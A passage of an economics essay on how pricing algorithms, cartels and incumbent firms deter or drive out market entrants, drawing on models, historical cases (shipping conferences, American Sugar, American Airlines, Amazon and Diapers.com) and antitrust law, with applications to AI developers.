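| Full commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Full speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| (Cartel) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With commitment alone, the algorithmic firm acts as a price leader. It sets a fairly high price, and the rival undercuts it slightly and earns more. With speed alone, the roles are reversed. Either advantage alone raises prices by at most 14 per cent, but together they roughly double prices.

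The formula shows why the firm needs both. If it charged 1.93 but could not respond within the period, the rival would do best by charging about 1.31, leaving the firm with a profit of 0.40. A fast program immediately undercuts the rival after any such price cut, so the rival gains nothing from making one.

Without commitment, the firm would be tempted to depart from the program's price. Once the rival charges 2.15, the firm could drop its price to about 1.38 and earn 1.43 instead of 1.21, which would leave the rival with only 0.17. A rival that expected this would never charge 2.15. It does so only because the program, while it is in force, will set the firm's price at 1.93 in response.

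Customers end up slightly worse off than under a cartel, even though the firms have made no agreement. Brown and MacKay call this coercion, and the result holds under several changes to the model. With ten rivals, prices under full speed and commitment are still 18 per cent above the competitive level. The rival also does not need to know that an algorithm exists. In one simulation, it reached the high price after about 20 periods by raising its price whenever its last increase had been profitable and lowering it otherwise.

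### Pushed up or pushed out

The rival in this model is already in the market, and the algorithm pushes it to raise its price. The rival earns 0.76, slightly more than the 0.75 it would earn under ordinary competition. A newcomer would therefore do no worse against a coercive incumbent of this kind than against an ordinary competitor. The incumbent's high prices make entry more attractive, particularly for anyone who can enter and leave quickly.

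The same tools could keep a newcomer out. Brown and MacKay consider a harsher rule, under which the algorithm sets its price at cost, which is zero in their example, whenever a rival disobeys. A firm that always faced that price could earn at most 0.33 a period, by charging two-thirds. If staying in business costs 0.5 a period, the firm would enter against an ordinary competitor, because it would earn 0.75, but not against an incumbent committed to pricing at cost whenever anyone enters.

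By the same formula, the incumbent earns about 1.67 when the other firm sells nothing, compared with 1.21 by coercing a rival, so it would prefer exclusion if it could achieve it. How attractive exclusion is therefore depends on how long a program can bind its owner to a response that loses money.

### How long the rule has to last

The entry game gives a rough answer. Suppose a program fights every entrant, although its owner would rather accommodate them. In each period there is some chance that the owner rewrites the program, after which the two firms share the market. The entrant loses 2 in each period of fighting and earns 4 in each period of sharing. With a discount factor *d*, staying is worthwhile for the entrant if the chance of a rewrite in each period is at least (1 − *d*)/(2*d*).

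If a period is a year and *d* is 0.9, that is one chance in 18. To deter a newcomer that can wait, the program would have to run unrevised for 18 years on average, which no pricing software is likely to do. But if the market has an even chance of disappearing within a year, so that *d* is about one half, an average of two years is enough. Rapid change reduces both what a newcomer can gain by outlasting a program and what an incumbent can gain from a fight, but an incumbent that has already committed itself to fighting can no longer decide whether the fight is worthwhile.

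A newcomer short of cash is easier to deter. If it has enough money for only three bad years and the incumbent's program has a one in ten chance of being rewritten each year, there is a 73 per cent chance that the program will still be fighting entry when the newcomer's money runs out.

Brown and MacKay's evidence that software binds its owners is mostly about habit. Firms rarely rewrite their rules, and vendors sell the programs as something to set and forget. One source they cite praises a program for eliminating rash decisions. That may be enough commitment when the program makes money, as it does under coercion, but if it loses money every day, its owner has a reason to change the settings. Outsiders could prevent such changes, however. Brown and MacKay note that an online marketplace can control how often its sellers change their prices or switch programs, and that a marketplace that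 sells its own products has an incentive to reserve the fastest and most binding technology for itself.

### Leslie's case that algorithms revive predatory pricing

Leslie (2023), in *Predatory Pricing Algorithms*, sees far more danger in algorithms. He argues that they overcome the Chicago School's objections about cost, credibility and recoupment. A predator can use them to find its rival's customers and sell below cost only to those customers. Algorithms can commit to a price war in ways people cannot. They also offer new ways to recover the losses afterwards, such as locking customers in and manipulating prices.

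His argument about losses is the strongest. Suppose an incumbent has ten customers, each bringing in a profit of 1 a month, and a newcomer can serve one of them. If the incumbent lets that customer go, it earns 9 a month. If it fights by selling to all ten at 2 below cost, it loses 20, which is 29 worse. If it sells below cost only to the contested customer, it loses 2 there and earns 9 from the others, which is only 2 worse. Since keeping that customer is worth 1 a month, a month of general price cuts takes 29 months to earn back, while a month of targeted cuts takes two.

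Cheng and Nowag (2023), in *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion*, describe a company that did something similar with its suppliers. The ride-hailing firm Uber used a program called "Hell" to combine its own records with data on which drivers were available through a competitor, and so identify the drivers who worked for both. Uber then sent these drivers more passengers and offered them bonuses for completing a certain number of rides a week. The drivers did not know why. The competitor could not tell which drivers Uber was targeting, so to respond it would have had to pay all its drivers more, buy exclusivity from them or recruit replacements.

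Cheng and Nowag conclude that targeting could make recoupment so easy that in some cases there would be no need to prove it. They also admit that it is unclear whether algorithms can single out wavering customers precisely, or soon will. In the later *Tying in the age of algorithms*, Cheng still writes that personalised pricing may alter predatory pricing. Even precise targeting would have limits, because customers who learn that others pay less will ask for the same price, and a newcomer that approaches all ten customers at once forces the incumbent to cut its price for all of them.

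Targeted discounts also do little to build an incumbent's reputation for fighting newcomers, because private discounts defeat each newcomer without deterring the next. To deter others, the incumbent would have to let the discounts become known, which would also reveal them to its other customers.

Leslie's claim about commitment is weaker because a program's owner can rewrite it. A program is still a better commitment than a manager's word, but deterring a patient newcomer may require a commitment lasting many years. His third argument, about recoupment, is harder to assess in general. If software can lock customers in, a rival that has been driven out will have little reason to return, and his other two arguments matter less.

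### Hidden rules and gullible ones

A pricing rule deters only firms that know about it. Brown and MacKay's main model assumes that the rival understands the algorithm's threat. In their simulations the rival does not need this knowledge, because it learns from the results of its own price changes, but a firm that has not yet entered has no results to learn from. It can see an incumbent's prices and perhaps guess from their movements that software sets them, but it cannot see how far the software would go in a price war or who could switch it off. The incumbent could solve this problem by publishing the rule, but that would also give competition authorities evidence of a plan to exclude rivals.

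A newcomer that does work out the rule may be able to exploit it. Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, lists the usual settings for an online retailer's program: which competitor to follow, where to price relative to it, a floor and a ceiling. A newcomer with ten units to sell could price them at almost nothing and drag down the price of an incumbent that sells thousands. The floor protects the incumbent from this tactic, but it also limits the incumbent's threat to cut prices, since the program can't deter a newcomer that can make a profit at the floor.

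Schwartz is mainly concerned with prices going up. He calls an algorithm gullible if it mechanically bases its price on a competitor's, so that the competitor can lead it upwards. US regulators accuse Amazon of leading other online stores' prices up in this way. A newcomer facing a gullible incumbent could choose a high price for both of them. Brown and MacKay similarly find that if an algorithm only matches the rival's price, and does so instantly, both firms end up charging the cartel price. Matching removes the reward for undercutting, which hurts a newcomer that can offer only a lower price, but one with loyal customers of its own may do very well.

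Fixed rules can also go badly wrong. Schwartz recalls two Amazon booksellers, one charging 0.9983 times the other's price and the other charging 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the price of a book about flies reached $24 million. Owners who have seen such failures will want to be able to override the rules, which again weakens the commitment.

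### What repricing software has done to prices

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff estimates that online retail sellers who adopted automatic repricing tools cut their own prices by 16.93 per cent, and that market prices fell by 9.67 per cent. The software therefore increased competition at first. Lower prices help customers but discourage anyone who planned to enter with a low price, although newcomers can buy the same tools.

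The companies that make the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which raise the price at regular intervals in the hope that competitors will follow. Where a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. Musolff's model suggests that the average price over such a cycle is the monopoly price. These cycles were still rare in his data, even though every product he studied had at least one seller using a repricing tool. He warns that they could become much more common.

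Large retailers change prices at very different speeds. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked allergy medicines at the five largest online sellers and found that two changed prices within the hour, one daily and two only once a week, early on Sunday mornings. For the same products, the daily seller charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly sellers about 30 per cent more. Their simulation puts average prices 5 per cent above what they would be if all five changed prices at the same speed. This estimate is weaker evidence than the observed price gaps because it depends on a model fitted to the data.

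Evidence from petrol stations is mixed on whether one fast firm can raise prices by itself. In the German study by Assad and colleagues, margins in two-station markets rose only where both stations had adopted pricing software. Brown and MacKay interpret this as a sign of collusion, or of commitment by both stations, rather than of one station coercing the other. Byrne and colleagues (2025) studied a market where a legal settlement stopped one petrol retailer from quickly observing and reacting to its rivals' prices. According to Brown and MacKay, Byrne and colleagues found that this difference in speed raised prices.

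All these studies measure prices, and none measures how many firms decided not to enter. Their results could even point towards more entry, because higher margins attract newcomers unless something else keeps them out. Musolff's threshold suggests that incumbents would want to keep them out. If five serious competitors have raised a market's price by 11 per cent, a sixth puts that gain at risk for all of them. Each of the five would want the newcomer to leave, but would prefer that one of the others pay for the price war needed to drive it out.

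## Can several incumbents share the cost of punishing an entrant?

Incumbents that drive out a newcomer provide a public good, something that also benefits those who did not pay for it. Das Varma and De Stefano (2022), in *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy*, treat entry deterrence as a public good among incumbents when there is more than one. The same applies to other methods, such as lobbying for rules that hinder entry or launching extra products to leave newcomers no gap in the market.

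### Who pays for the price war?

Suppose an entrant has arrived in a market with three incumbents. If it stays, each incumbent will lose 4 in profits. Driving it out takes a price war that costs 9 in total. Winning it would save the incumbents 12 between them, so a single owner of all three would fight. No incumbent would fight alone, since it would spend 9 to save 4.

If the three split the cost equally, each pays 3 to save 4 and gains 1. But each would gain 4 if the other two could drive the entrant out without its help. If all three wait for the others, nobody fights. *Entry and Predation*, a study of British shipping cartels, explains that Chicago-school sceptics see this free-rider problem as an extra reason to doubt that cartels attack entrants.

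How serious the problem is depends on whether two firms could drive out the entrant without the third. The table shows what one incumbent gains if fighting costs each firm 3. In the middle columns, the entrant leaves only if all three fight. In the last two columns, it has an even chance of leaving if two fight.

| What the other two do | It fights (all three needed) | It holds back (all three needed) | It fights (two may be enough) | It holds back (two may be enough) |
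|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fight | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One fights | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Neither fights | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

When it takes all three incumbents to drive out the entrant, each does best by fighting if it expects the others to fight, because the entrant would otherwise stay, and by holding back if it expects them to hold back. Either outcome can last, so the incumbents need a way to coordinate on the one they prefer.

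When two firms may be enough to succeed, each firm does better by holding back, whatever the others do. Nobody fights, even though the three firms would have gained a combined 3 if they had all fought. More generally, if two firms succeed with probability *p*, each firm prefers to leave the fight to the other two once *p* is above one quarter, but the group does best with all three fighting until *p* reaches three quarters. Between those values, free-riding costs the incumbents money.

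### When rivals pay anyway

In the early models of entry against several incumbents, free-riding did little harm, though the reasons varied between models. In *Strategic Deterrence of Sequential Entry into an Industry* (Bernheim 1984), firms try to enter one after another, and each incumbent decides separately how much to spend on stopping them. As in the middle columns of the table, either nobody spends anything or the incumbents spend just enough to keep the entrant out. According to Kovenock, in *Free riding in noncooperative entry deterrence with differentiated products*, Bernheim concentrated on the second outcome whenever it was profitable for the incumbents as a group, because informal communication would probably lead them to it. The result therefore assumes that incumbents can coordinate and know exactly how much deterrence costs.

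Because firms arrive in sequence, a newcomer also has to consider who will enter after it. Bernheim found that policies meant to reduce concentration, such as entry subsidies or penalties for anticompetitive conduct, may increase it. For instance, if a policy stops incumbents from keeping out later firms, the first newcomer is easier to deter because it expects a crowded market and lower profits.

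*Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem* (Gilbert and Vives, 1986) models incumbents that deter entry without communicating, by producing more of a product that is identical across firms. The entrant has to pay a fixed cost, so it stays out if the incumbents' combined output leaves too little demand for it to recover that cost. Suppose 90 units are enough to keep it out and each sells for 0.2 above cost. An incumbent that makes 30 of them earns 6, and one that makes 40 earns 8, so each wants to make a larger share of the 90. Sometimes they keep the entrant out even though every incumbent would earn more if they all produced less and let it in.

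The assumption that deterrence earns money fits some of what AI companies do. A developer that builds more computing capacity than it needs today may be able to rent out the rest, so it doesn't need its rivals to share the cost, even if the extra capacity also protects them by discouraging newcomers. The assumption doesn't hold for selling below cost. Every extra sale adds to the loss, so each incumbent would rather a rival made it.

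Free-riding can still occur in this model if the incumbents' products differ. A firm that makes more of its own distinct product lowers its own price, so it may earn more if a rival produces the extra units. Kovenock shows that, if products differ enough, incumbents can admit an entrant even when all would have earned more by keeping it out. With moderate differences, they still tend to deter entry too much.

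*Noncooperative Entry Deterrence, Uncertainty, and the Free Rider Problem* (Waldman, 1987) dropped the assumption that incumbents know how much deterrence costs. The uncertainty made incumbents spend too little on deterrence in Bernheim's setting, as in the last two columns of the table, but it made no difference in Gilbert and Vives's setting because the extra output was still profitable. Models with a sequence of entrants also give conflicting results. *The Role of Multiple Potential Entrants/Sequential Entry in Noncooperative Entry Deterrence* (Waldman, 1991) found that plausible changes to Bernheim's model were enough to make incumbents spend too little.

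A price war against a new AI developer would look more like the case in which free-riding is a problem. The incumbents would lose money on each sale, and they could only guess how long the newcomer's investors would keep funding it. That uncertainty would tempt each firm to hold back in the hope that the others could drive the newcomer out without its help.

### Mergers and lobbying

A merger can reduce the temptation to leave the fighting to others. If two of the three incumbents merged, the merged firm would have 8 at stake instead of 4. It still wouldn't pay 9 to fight alone, but if the merger also raised its profits, it would have more to lose from entry and might fight alone. Das Varma and De Stefano show that such a merger can make entry less likely even though higher profits attract newcomers. They add that authorities may therefore learn less than they think from evidence that firms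 entered the market before the merger.

Their main example is the merger that the US cable companies Comcast and Time Warner Cable proposed in 2014. The two companies served different areas and hardly competed for subscribers, but both were losing viewers to streaming services such as Netflix. Both also sold the internet connections that carried those services, so both would gain if regulators let them slow streaming traffic down. Either could leave the lobbying to the other, but a merged company would have had no one to leave it to, and Das Varma and De Stefano expect it would have lobbied harder. The companies abandoned the merger after regulators objected.

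Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Das Varma and De Stefano cite a study by Cowgill and colleagues, which found that firms lobbied more after mergers made their industries more concentrated. This is consistent with less free-riding, but it does not show that the lobbying kept entrants out.

Lobbying is also easier to pay for jointly than a price war. The US Supreme Court has protected companies from antitrust liability when they petition the government, even for measures that harm competition. A trade association could charge each member in proportion to what it would gain from keeping a newcomer out, but doing so to fund a price war would invite prosecution. The association could not charge outside firms, such as the mobile networks in the cable example, which would have benefited from the same rules but belonged to a different association.

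### High prices attract the next entrant

Collusion can raise incumbents' profits, which gives them more reason to fight entrants, but the high prices also attract entrants. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of many cartels and found that cheating sometimes broke them up, but that entry and the need to adapt the agreement to changing conditions were bigger problems.

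*How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* (Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos, 2014) models two incumbents in a growing market. A third firm will enter once the market is large enough to cover its entry cost. The table gives each firm's profit in a market of a given size, scaled to whole numbers.

| Firms in the market | If they compete | If they collude |
|---|---|---|
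| Two incumbents | 16 | 18 |
| Two incumbents and the entrant | 9 | 12 |

If the incumbents admit the entrant to their cartel at once, the entrant expects to earn 12 and enters early. They can delay entry by admitting it gradually, on worse terms at first. They can also plan to stop colluding when it enters, so that it expects to earn only 9 and waits longer. Sometimes they do best not to collude at all, because each earns 16 when the two compete but only 12 when they share a cartel with the entrant.

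The incumbents earn the most by threatening to punish entry the way they would punish cheating within the cartel. They would flood the market until the price fell to zero, then return to high prices. If any firm failed to take part, the punishment would start again. An entrant that believes this threat expects to gain nothing and stays out. Each incumbent then earns 18 in every period without having to fight, provided that they can coordinate on such a harsh response.

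In *Collusion in Dynamic Oligopolies in the Presence of Entry Threats*, Stenbacka (1990) proves that threats of this kind can sustain some collusion even when entry is almost free, if the firms are patient. In 1989, Joseph Harrington had described similar exceptions to the rule that entry destroys collusion.

Colluding incumbents can also deter free-riding by punishing firms that sit out a price war. Suppose three colluding incumbents each earn 12 a period and would earn 9 if they competed. One of them sits out a price war that would have cost it 3, and the other two respond by competing from then on. The firm saves 3 once but loses 3 in every later period. As in the earlier calculation for a single incumbent, it does at least as well by joining the price war if the discount factor *d* is at least one half. This works only if the incumbents are already colluding, because otherwise the other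 two can't punish the firm by ending collusion.

### Why incumbents may turn on each other

Firms strong enough to drive out a newcomer may also be strong enough to drive out each other. Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, studies firms that can go bankrupt and whose financial strength changes over time. Suppose two firms could share a monopoly worth 100 equally, but the stronger one has a 70 per cent chance of winning a price war. If it is patient enough to ignore the temporary losses, it can expect about 70 from fighting, compared with 50 from sharing.

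The weaker firm could offer the stronger one 70 to keep the peace. But the weaker firm may later pull ahead, and it will then want 70 for itself. It cannot credibly promise to keep paying, so the firm that is ahead now fights while it has the advantage. Wiseman proves that, under conditions like these and with no possibility of entry, patient firms start a price war almost at once and continue until at most one is left. During one such war in the 1820s, over steamboat passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan, Cornelius Vanderbilt's company offered free travel and a free dinner.

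The result depends on the products being similar. If each firm has its own customers, and the two together can earn twice as much as either could alone, neither gains enough from eliminating the other. The result also changes if new firms can enter. Suppose a newcomer is as strong as each incumbent and would have to pay 30 to enter. Against one incumbent, it has an even chance of winning a monopoly worth 100, so it expects to win 50 and enters. Against three incumbents that all keep fighting it, its chance is one in four, so it expects to win 25 and stays out.

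Wiseman shows that a large enough group of patient firms can charge the monopoly price and deter every newcomer by threatening to fight it together. The threat of entry can therefore give incumbents a reason to keep each other in business. The monopoly price is only one possible equilibrium outcome, and other equilibria have lower prices. To deter entry this way, AI incumbents would need to have similar enough interests to fight on the same side and to fear newcomers more than they feared each other.

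### What cartels did about outsiders

Levenstein and Suslow found that sophisticated cartels took steps to make entry harder. In *Cartels as Two-Stage Mechanisms*, Heeb, Kovacic and colleagues (2009) describe a common sequence in which members first agree to stop competing with each other, then use the methods of a dominant firm against outsiders, such as predatory pricing, exclusive deals and blocking entry. Heeb and colleagues argue that if the members used none of these methods before forming the cartel, the likely purpose is to protect the cartel's power.

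Some cartels used a formula to share the cost. When the vitamin makers Roche and BASF feared that the US producer Coors would export its surplus vitamin B2, they agreed in 1993 that Roche would buy half of Coors's capacity. BASF would buy some of this from Roche so that they split the burden 62 to 38, the same ratio as their sales quotas. *Dominant-Firm Conduct by Cartels* (Grinberg, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports similar arrangements in steel, nitrogen and explosives. The nitrogen cartel charged its members in proportion to their sales and used the money to pay Belgian producers to limit their output.

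Other cartels attacked outsiders directly. Members of a carbon and graphite products cartel agreed not to supply graphite to the firm EKL and to undercut it with every customer. One member eventually took EKL over. A citric acid cartel kept a "Serbia list" of Chinese producers whose customers it targeted with low prices. Targeting the price cuts limited their cost, as it would for an incumbent with pricing software.

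Outsiders also made it harder to catch members who cheated, because a lost customer might have gone to an outsider instead of another member. In the vitamin C cartel, low-priced Chinese producers had pushed the price down by about a third by 1995, and Roche accused its fellow member Takeda of misstating its sales. Grinberg and colleagues therefore argue that a cartel gains more from removing outsiders when it has trouble monitoring its own members, provided it is organised enough to remove them.

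All these cartels were caught, and many of the European Commission decisions that Grinberg and colleagues use give little detail about how the cartel worked. These cases therefore show that rivals can share the cost of exclusion, but not how often they succeed. The cartels also relied on meetings, quotas and payments between firms, so they are weak evidence that firms whose software merely reacts to each other's prices could do the same.

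### What software would change

No study covered here tests whether software helps several firms punish an entrant together, so we have to infer its likely effects from the models and the cartel record.

Where prices are public, incumbents can use software to detect immediately which of them have joined a price war. This makes sitting out less tempting. In the example of the firm that sat out the fight, if the others can respond in a tenth of a period, the firm saves 0.3 before they react instead of 3. Public prices might also weaken one motive for attacking newcomers, since a cartel that can monitor every seller's price no longer has to remove outsiders to detect cheating by its own members. But AI companies can give large customers private discounts that rivals' software cannot detect.

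A program that follows a fixed rule could also help incumbents avoid fighting each other. Wiseman notes that if firms could commit to future prices, a price war would no longer be inevitable, because a weak firm could credibly promise a strong one a high share of the profits permanently. But the weak firm could still rewrite its program, and it would most want to do so when the promise matters, after it has become the stronger firm.

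Software doesn't make the incumbents' costs equal. Suppose the market shares of the three incumbents in the opening example split the cost of 9 into 6, 2 and 1. If each still saves 4, the largest loses 2 by fighting, so it doesn't take part. The others could compensate it, but payments between rivals are strong evidence of a cartel. In a later study, Levenstein and Suslow found that a third of international cartels compensated members whose sales differed from the agreed shares, and that cartels that retaliated against cheating members were more likely to break up.

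Differences between products can make it easier or harder to punish an entrant. A newcomer with a cheap coding model mostly threatens the incumbent that earns the most from programmers. If driving it out saves the three incumbents 10, 1 and 1 instead of 4 each, that incumbent will pay the full cost of 9 itself, and the other two will benefit without paying. Incumbents may therefore not need to coordinate when their stakes are unequal, as they must when their stakes are equal.

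Mistrust among incumbents matters most when they try to cut off a new deployer. In a price war against a new developer, one incumbent's price cuts do some damage even if the others do nothing. But a refusal to supply a deployer fails if a single incumbent with a good enough model sells to it, and that incumbent gets all of the deployer's business. The others can use software to detect this only if the software can find out who is supplying the deployer.

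The group of incumbents may also change before the benefits arrive, since AI developers rarely stay competitive for long. If one of the three incumbents expects a 50% chance of falling behind by the time the entrant leaves, its expected saving drops from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it has to pay. It will not join the fight, and if all three are needed, the other two will have no reason to start.

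## What happened when incumbents in other industries attacked entrants?

British shipping lines dealt with the free-rider problem between 1879 and 1929, when they ran cartels, called conferences, on the routes linking Britain with South Africa, India and the Far East. The roughly five to fifteen members of each conference fixed freight rates and divided up the sailings. No competition law prohibited the cartels, so members discussed their price wars openly in letters and minutes, some of which survive.

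### Which newcomers the shipping cartels fought

*Entry and Predation*, by the economist Fiona Scott Morton, covers 47 attempts by other lines to enter these routes. The conferences started a price war in 14 cases. A typical war lasted three months and halved rates to the ports the newcomer served.

| Newcomer | Attempts | Price wars | Joined the cartel | Left the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than five years old | 14 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
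| Older | 33 | 6 | 32 | 1 |

The cartel drove the newcomer out in six of the price wars and admitted it in the other eight. Four more lines left without a war, under deals in which each side withdrew from the other's territory. The outcome for one young line is unclear.

A young line was about 36 percentage points more likely to face a price war than an older one, after allowing for its size and the state of trade. Scott Morton attributes the difference to money, because most managers of young lines already knew the business well but their firms had had little time to build up cash. The conferences also tended not to attack lines with large fleets. Podolny and Scott Morton (1999) found in *Social Status, Entry and Predation* that conferences were 40 per cent less likely to attack newcomers whose owners had high social status. Such owners may have been able to borrow more easily, or conference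 members may have trusted them to keep an agreement.

The members shared the cost of fighting. When the Strick Line moved into the Persian Gulf trade in 1903, one member offered to carry the others' cargo from Bombay to the Gulf for about a third of what they charged for the whole journey from Manchester. The minutes refer to "specially punishing Strick by making him take unremunerative rates". By the end of August the members were discussing an offer to let Strick sail to Bombay once a month if it gave up the Gulf trade. Members also commonly paid each other directly.

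Merchants also had a reason to stay with the cartel. They could reclaim a share of their freight bill, usually 10 per cent, but only if they used no other line for six months and then for another six to nine months. A merchant who tried a newcomer lost about a tenth of a year's freight bill, so the newcomer had to offer rates low enough to make up for that loss.

Extra ships on a route can lower rates, but they cannot explain why rates returned to their old level when the cartel admitted the newcomer. When Austrian Lloyd entered the Bombay trade in 1881, for example, the rate fell from 20 rupees to 5 and then went back to 20, although Austrian Lloyd had not left. The evidence is limited, because Scott Morton had no cost figures and only 14 wars to study. She also found little sign that the cartels fought to maintain a reputation, because the time since the last war did not affect the chance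 of another.

### American Sugar's price wars

The American Sugar Refining Company was a single firm, so it could act without persuading partners. In 1887 its predecessor, the Sugar Trust, combined 18 refiners that held 80 per cent of US capacity, and the price of refined sugar rose by 16 per cent. *Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006) studies the two price wars that followed.

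Claus Spreckels, a West Coast sugar refiner, opened a large refinery in Philadelphia in December 1889. After two years of low prices, American Sugar bought it and three smaller independent refineries, and then held 95 per cent of capacity in the eastern market.

The second war began with Arbuckle Brothers, the leading US coffee roaster, which bought sugar from American Sugar and packed it in small packages with a patented machine. After failing to get a discount, Arbuckle announced that it would refine its own sugar. American Sugar responded by buying a coffee roaster and starting a price war in coffee. When Arbuckle's refinery and another built by a newcomer, Doscher, opened in 1898, American Sugar's share of capacity fell from 88 to 77 per cent, and it cut sugar prices until 1900.

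Sugar refining is simple enough that economists can estimate its costs. Refining 100 pounds cost about 26 cents, not counting the raw sugar. In the mid-1890s refiners earned about 43 cents per 100 pounds after paying for both the raw sugar and the refining, but for much of the price war they lost an average of 7 cents.

The economist Richard Zerbe argued in 1969 that prices had simply returned to a competitive level after a cartel broke down, but he used yearly averages, which hide the months when American Sugar sold below cost. Genesove and Mullin also calculated what refiners of these sizes would have charged if they were competing. Actual prices were lower, even if the calculation assumes that raw sugar was the refiners' only cost.

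American Sugar limited its losses in the price wars. It let prices rise again in the summer, when people bought more sugar to preserve fruit and low prices would have cost it most. During the second war, it accepted losing up to about four dollars for every dollar the newcomers lost, and paused when the ratio rose above that.

The main benefit of the price wars to American Sugar was that it could buy rivals cheaply. It lost about $21 million in profits in the second war. Doscher and two older independents then sold out for $424,000 a year, although they could have expected to earn between $1.4 million and $4.5 million a year without a price war. The saving was a yearly return of 4 to 19 per cent on the cost of the war. In the first war, American Sugar secretly bought 45 per cent of Spreckels's refinery in 1891 but then let the price war resume. The three independents sold cheaply because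 they believed Spreckels was still fighting. The return on that war was about 19.5 per cent.

Most of the newcomers did well too. Spreckels earned 18 per cent a year on his investment. Arbuckle never sold out and earned nearly 12 per cent. The small refiners that entered in the mid-1890s did better still, because American Sugar left them alone for years. Its president, Henry Havemeyer, said of one small rival that "we could make our dividend without fighting him". Only Doscher, which had no other business and faced a price war immediately, lost money.

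### Cutting fares before a rival arrives

In both sugar wars, the newcomer had already built its refinery when the incumbent attacked. In the US airline industry, economists can also study what incumbents do when entry is only likely. Southwest, a low-cost airline, usually begins flying a route soon after it starts serving the airports at both ends. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) estimates that Southwest then has an 18.5 per cent chance of entering the route each quarter, about 70 times the chance when it serves only one of the airports.

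They studied 704 such routes between 1993 and 2004. By the time Southwest served both airports, the incumbents' fares on the route were 17 per cent lower than they had been two to three years earlier. After Southwest began flying the route, they were 29 per cent lower. Fares to neighbouring airports that Southwest did not serve hardly changed, so a city-wide fall in costs is unlikely to explain the cuts.

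It is less clear why the incumbents cut fares. On 223 routes, Southwest announced that it would start flying as soon as it arrived at the second airport, so the incumbents had little chance of stopping it. They made no significant fare cuts on those routes before it arrived, which suggests that they cut fares on the other routes to keep it out. But the data were too limited to show that the two groups of routes differed. The incumbents may instead have wanted to win travellers' loyalty before the competition began. If they were trying to keep Southwest out, they mostly failed, since it had entered 533 of the 704 routes by the end of 2004.

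Lawford (2025), in *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, repeated the analysis for 1999 to 2022 and found smaller fare cuts, of 6 to 8 per cent before Southwest entered and 16 to 18 per cent afterwards. Under a stricter statistical method, the early cuts could have been due to chance. Incumbents had instead begun to add seats, up to six quarters before the threat became concrete. Lawford also notes that fares in the earlier study had been falling for two years before Southwest served both airports. Incumbents may have anticipated the threat, or Southwest may have chosen routes where fares were already falling.

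### American Airlines and the cost test

In the mid-1990s, American Airlines added capacity at its Dallas/Fort Worth hub to fight several low-cost carriers, including Vanguard. American's own planning models had indicated that the added capacity would be unprofitable, according to the Tenth Circuit's appeal judgment in *United States of America v. AMR Corporation* (2003). Each rival failed to establish itself, moved elsewhere or closed, and American then usually kept some of the extra capacity.

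The US government argued that American Airlines accepted losses on four routes to scare rivals away from the rest of the hub, where it carried 70 per cent of passengers. Under *Brooke Group*, the government had to show both that American was likely to recoup its losses and that its prices were below an appropriate measure of cost.

The case failed without a trial because the courts did not accept the government's evidence that American had priced below cost. American's fares exceeded its average variable cost, so the government used figures from American's internal accounts to try to show that the extra flights lost money. Some of those figures included 97 to 99 per cent of the airline's total costs, even costs that the extra flights did not affect, such as that of its flight academy. Another test counted American's forgone profits as costs. The judges rejected all the tests, although they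 said they did not share earlier courts' incredulity about claims of predatory pricing.

The evidence on whether a reputation for attacking entrants deters others is mixed. Five new low-cost airlines came to American's Dallas hub between 1997 and 2000, which suggests that American had not scared everyone off. But low-cost airlines there together carried only 2.4 per cent of passengers, and some of the newcomers may have felt safer after the government sued American in May 1999.

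### Recoupment in the United States and Europe

The facts of *Brooke Group* are more relevant to an industry with several strong incumbents. Liggett, a small cigarette maker, had begun selling cheap generic cigarettes. Its larger rival Brown & Williamson introduced its own and gave wholesalers rebates so large that a jury could reasonably conclude it had sold them below cost for 18 months. Liggett said Brown & Williamson was trying to make it raise its prices, so that fewer smokers would abandon expensive brands.

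Brown & Williamson had only about 12 per cent of the cigarette market, so it could recover its losses only if the other large makers also kept prices high without agreeing to do so. The Supreme Court thought this the least likely way to recoup, because the firms would have to divide the losses and later gains without discussing them, infer each other's intentions from ambiguous price changes and resist the temptation to cheat. The Court declined to rule out such claims altogether, but Liggett lost its case.

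No plaintiff won a predatory pricing case in the United States between the *Brooke Group* judgment and 2022, according to an article in *Predatory Pricing*. *Beyond Brooke Group* (Hemphill and Weiser, 2018) nevertheless explains how to bring cases under that decision.

An accuser has less to prove under European law. In *AKZO* (1991), the European Court of Justice considered a dominant chemical company that had sold to a newcomer's customers below its average variable cost. The Court presumed that a dominant firm does this only to eliminate competitors. It also held that a price above average variable cost but below average *total* cost is illegal if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. An authority does not have to prove that the firm could recover its losses.

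European cases also recognise that a firm can recover its losses in a different market. An article in *Predatory Pricing* gives the example of Napp, a British drug maker that sold morphine tablets to hospitals and to patients with prescriptions from their doctors. Hospitals bought only 10 to 14 per cent of the tablets, so Napp could sell to them cheaply to protect the much larger market outside. An AI company that also sells cloud services or office software could cover its losses on AI in a similar way.

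### Amazon and Diapers.com

The journalist Brad Stone tells the story of Quidsi, a US start-up that sold diapers online as Diapers.com, in his 2013 history of Amazon, *The Everything Store*. Quidsi's founders turned down an early approach from Amazon, which then cut its diaper prices by up to 30 per cent. When Quidsi changed its own prices as an experiment, Amazon's prices moved in response, and the founders concluded that software was tracking their site. They estimated that Amazon would lose $100 million on diapers in three months. Investors became reluctant to put in more money, and in November 2010 Quidsi agreed to sell itself to Amazon for about $545 million, including debt.

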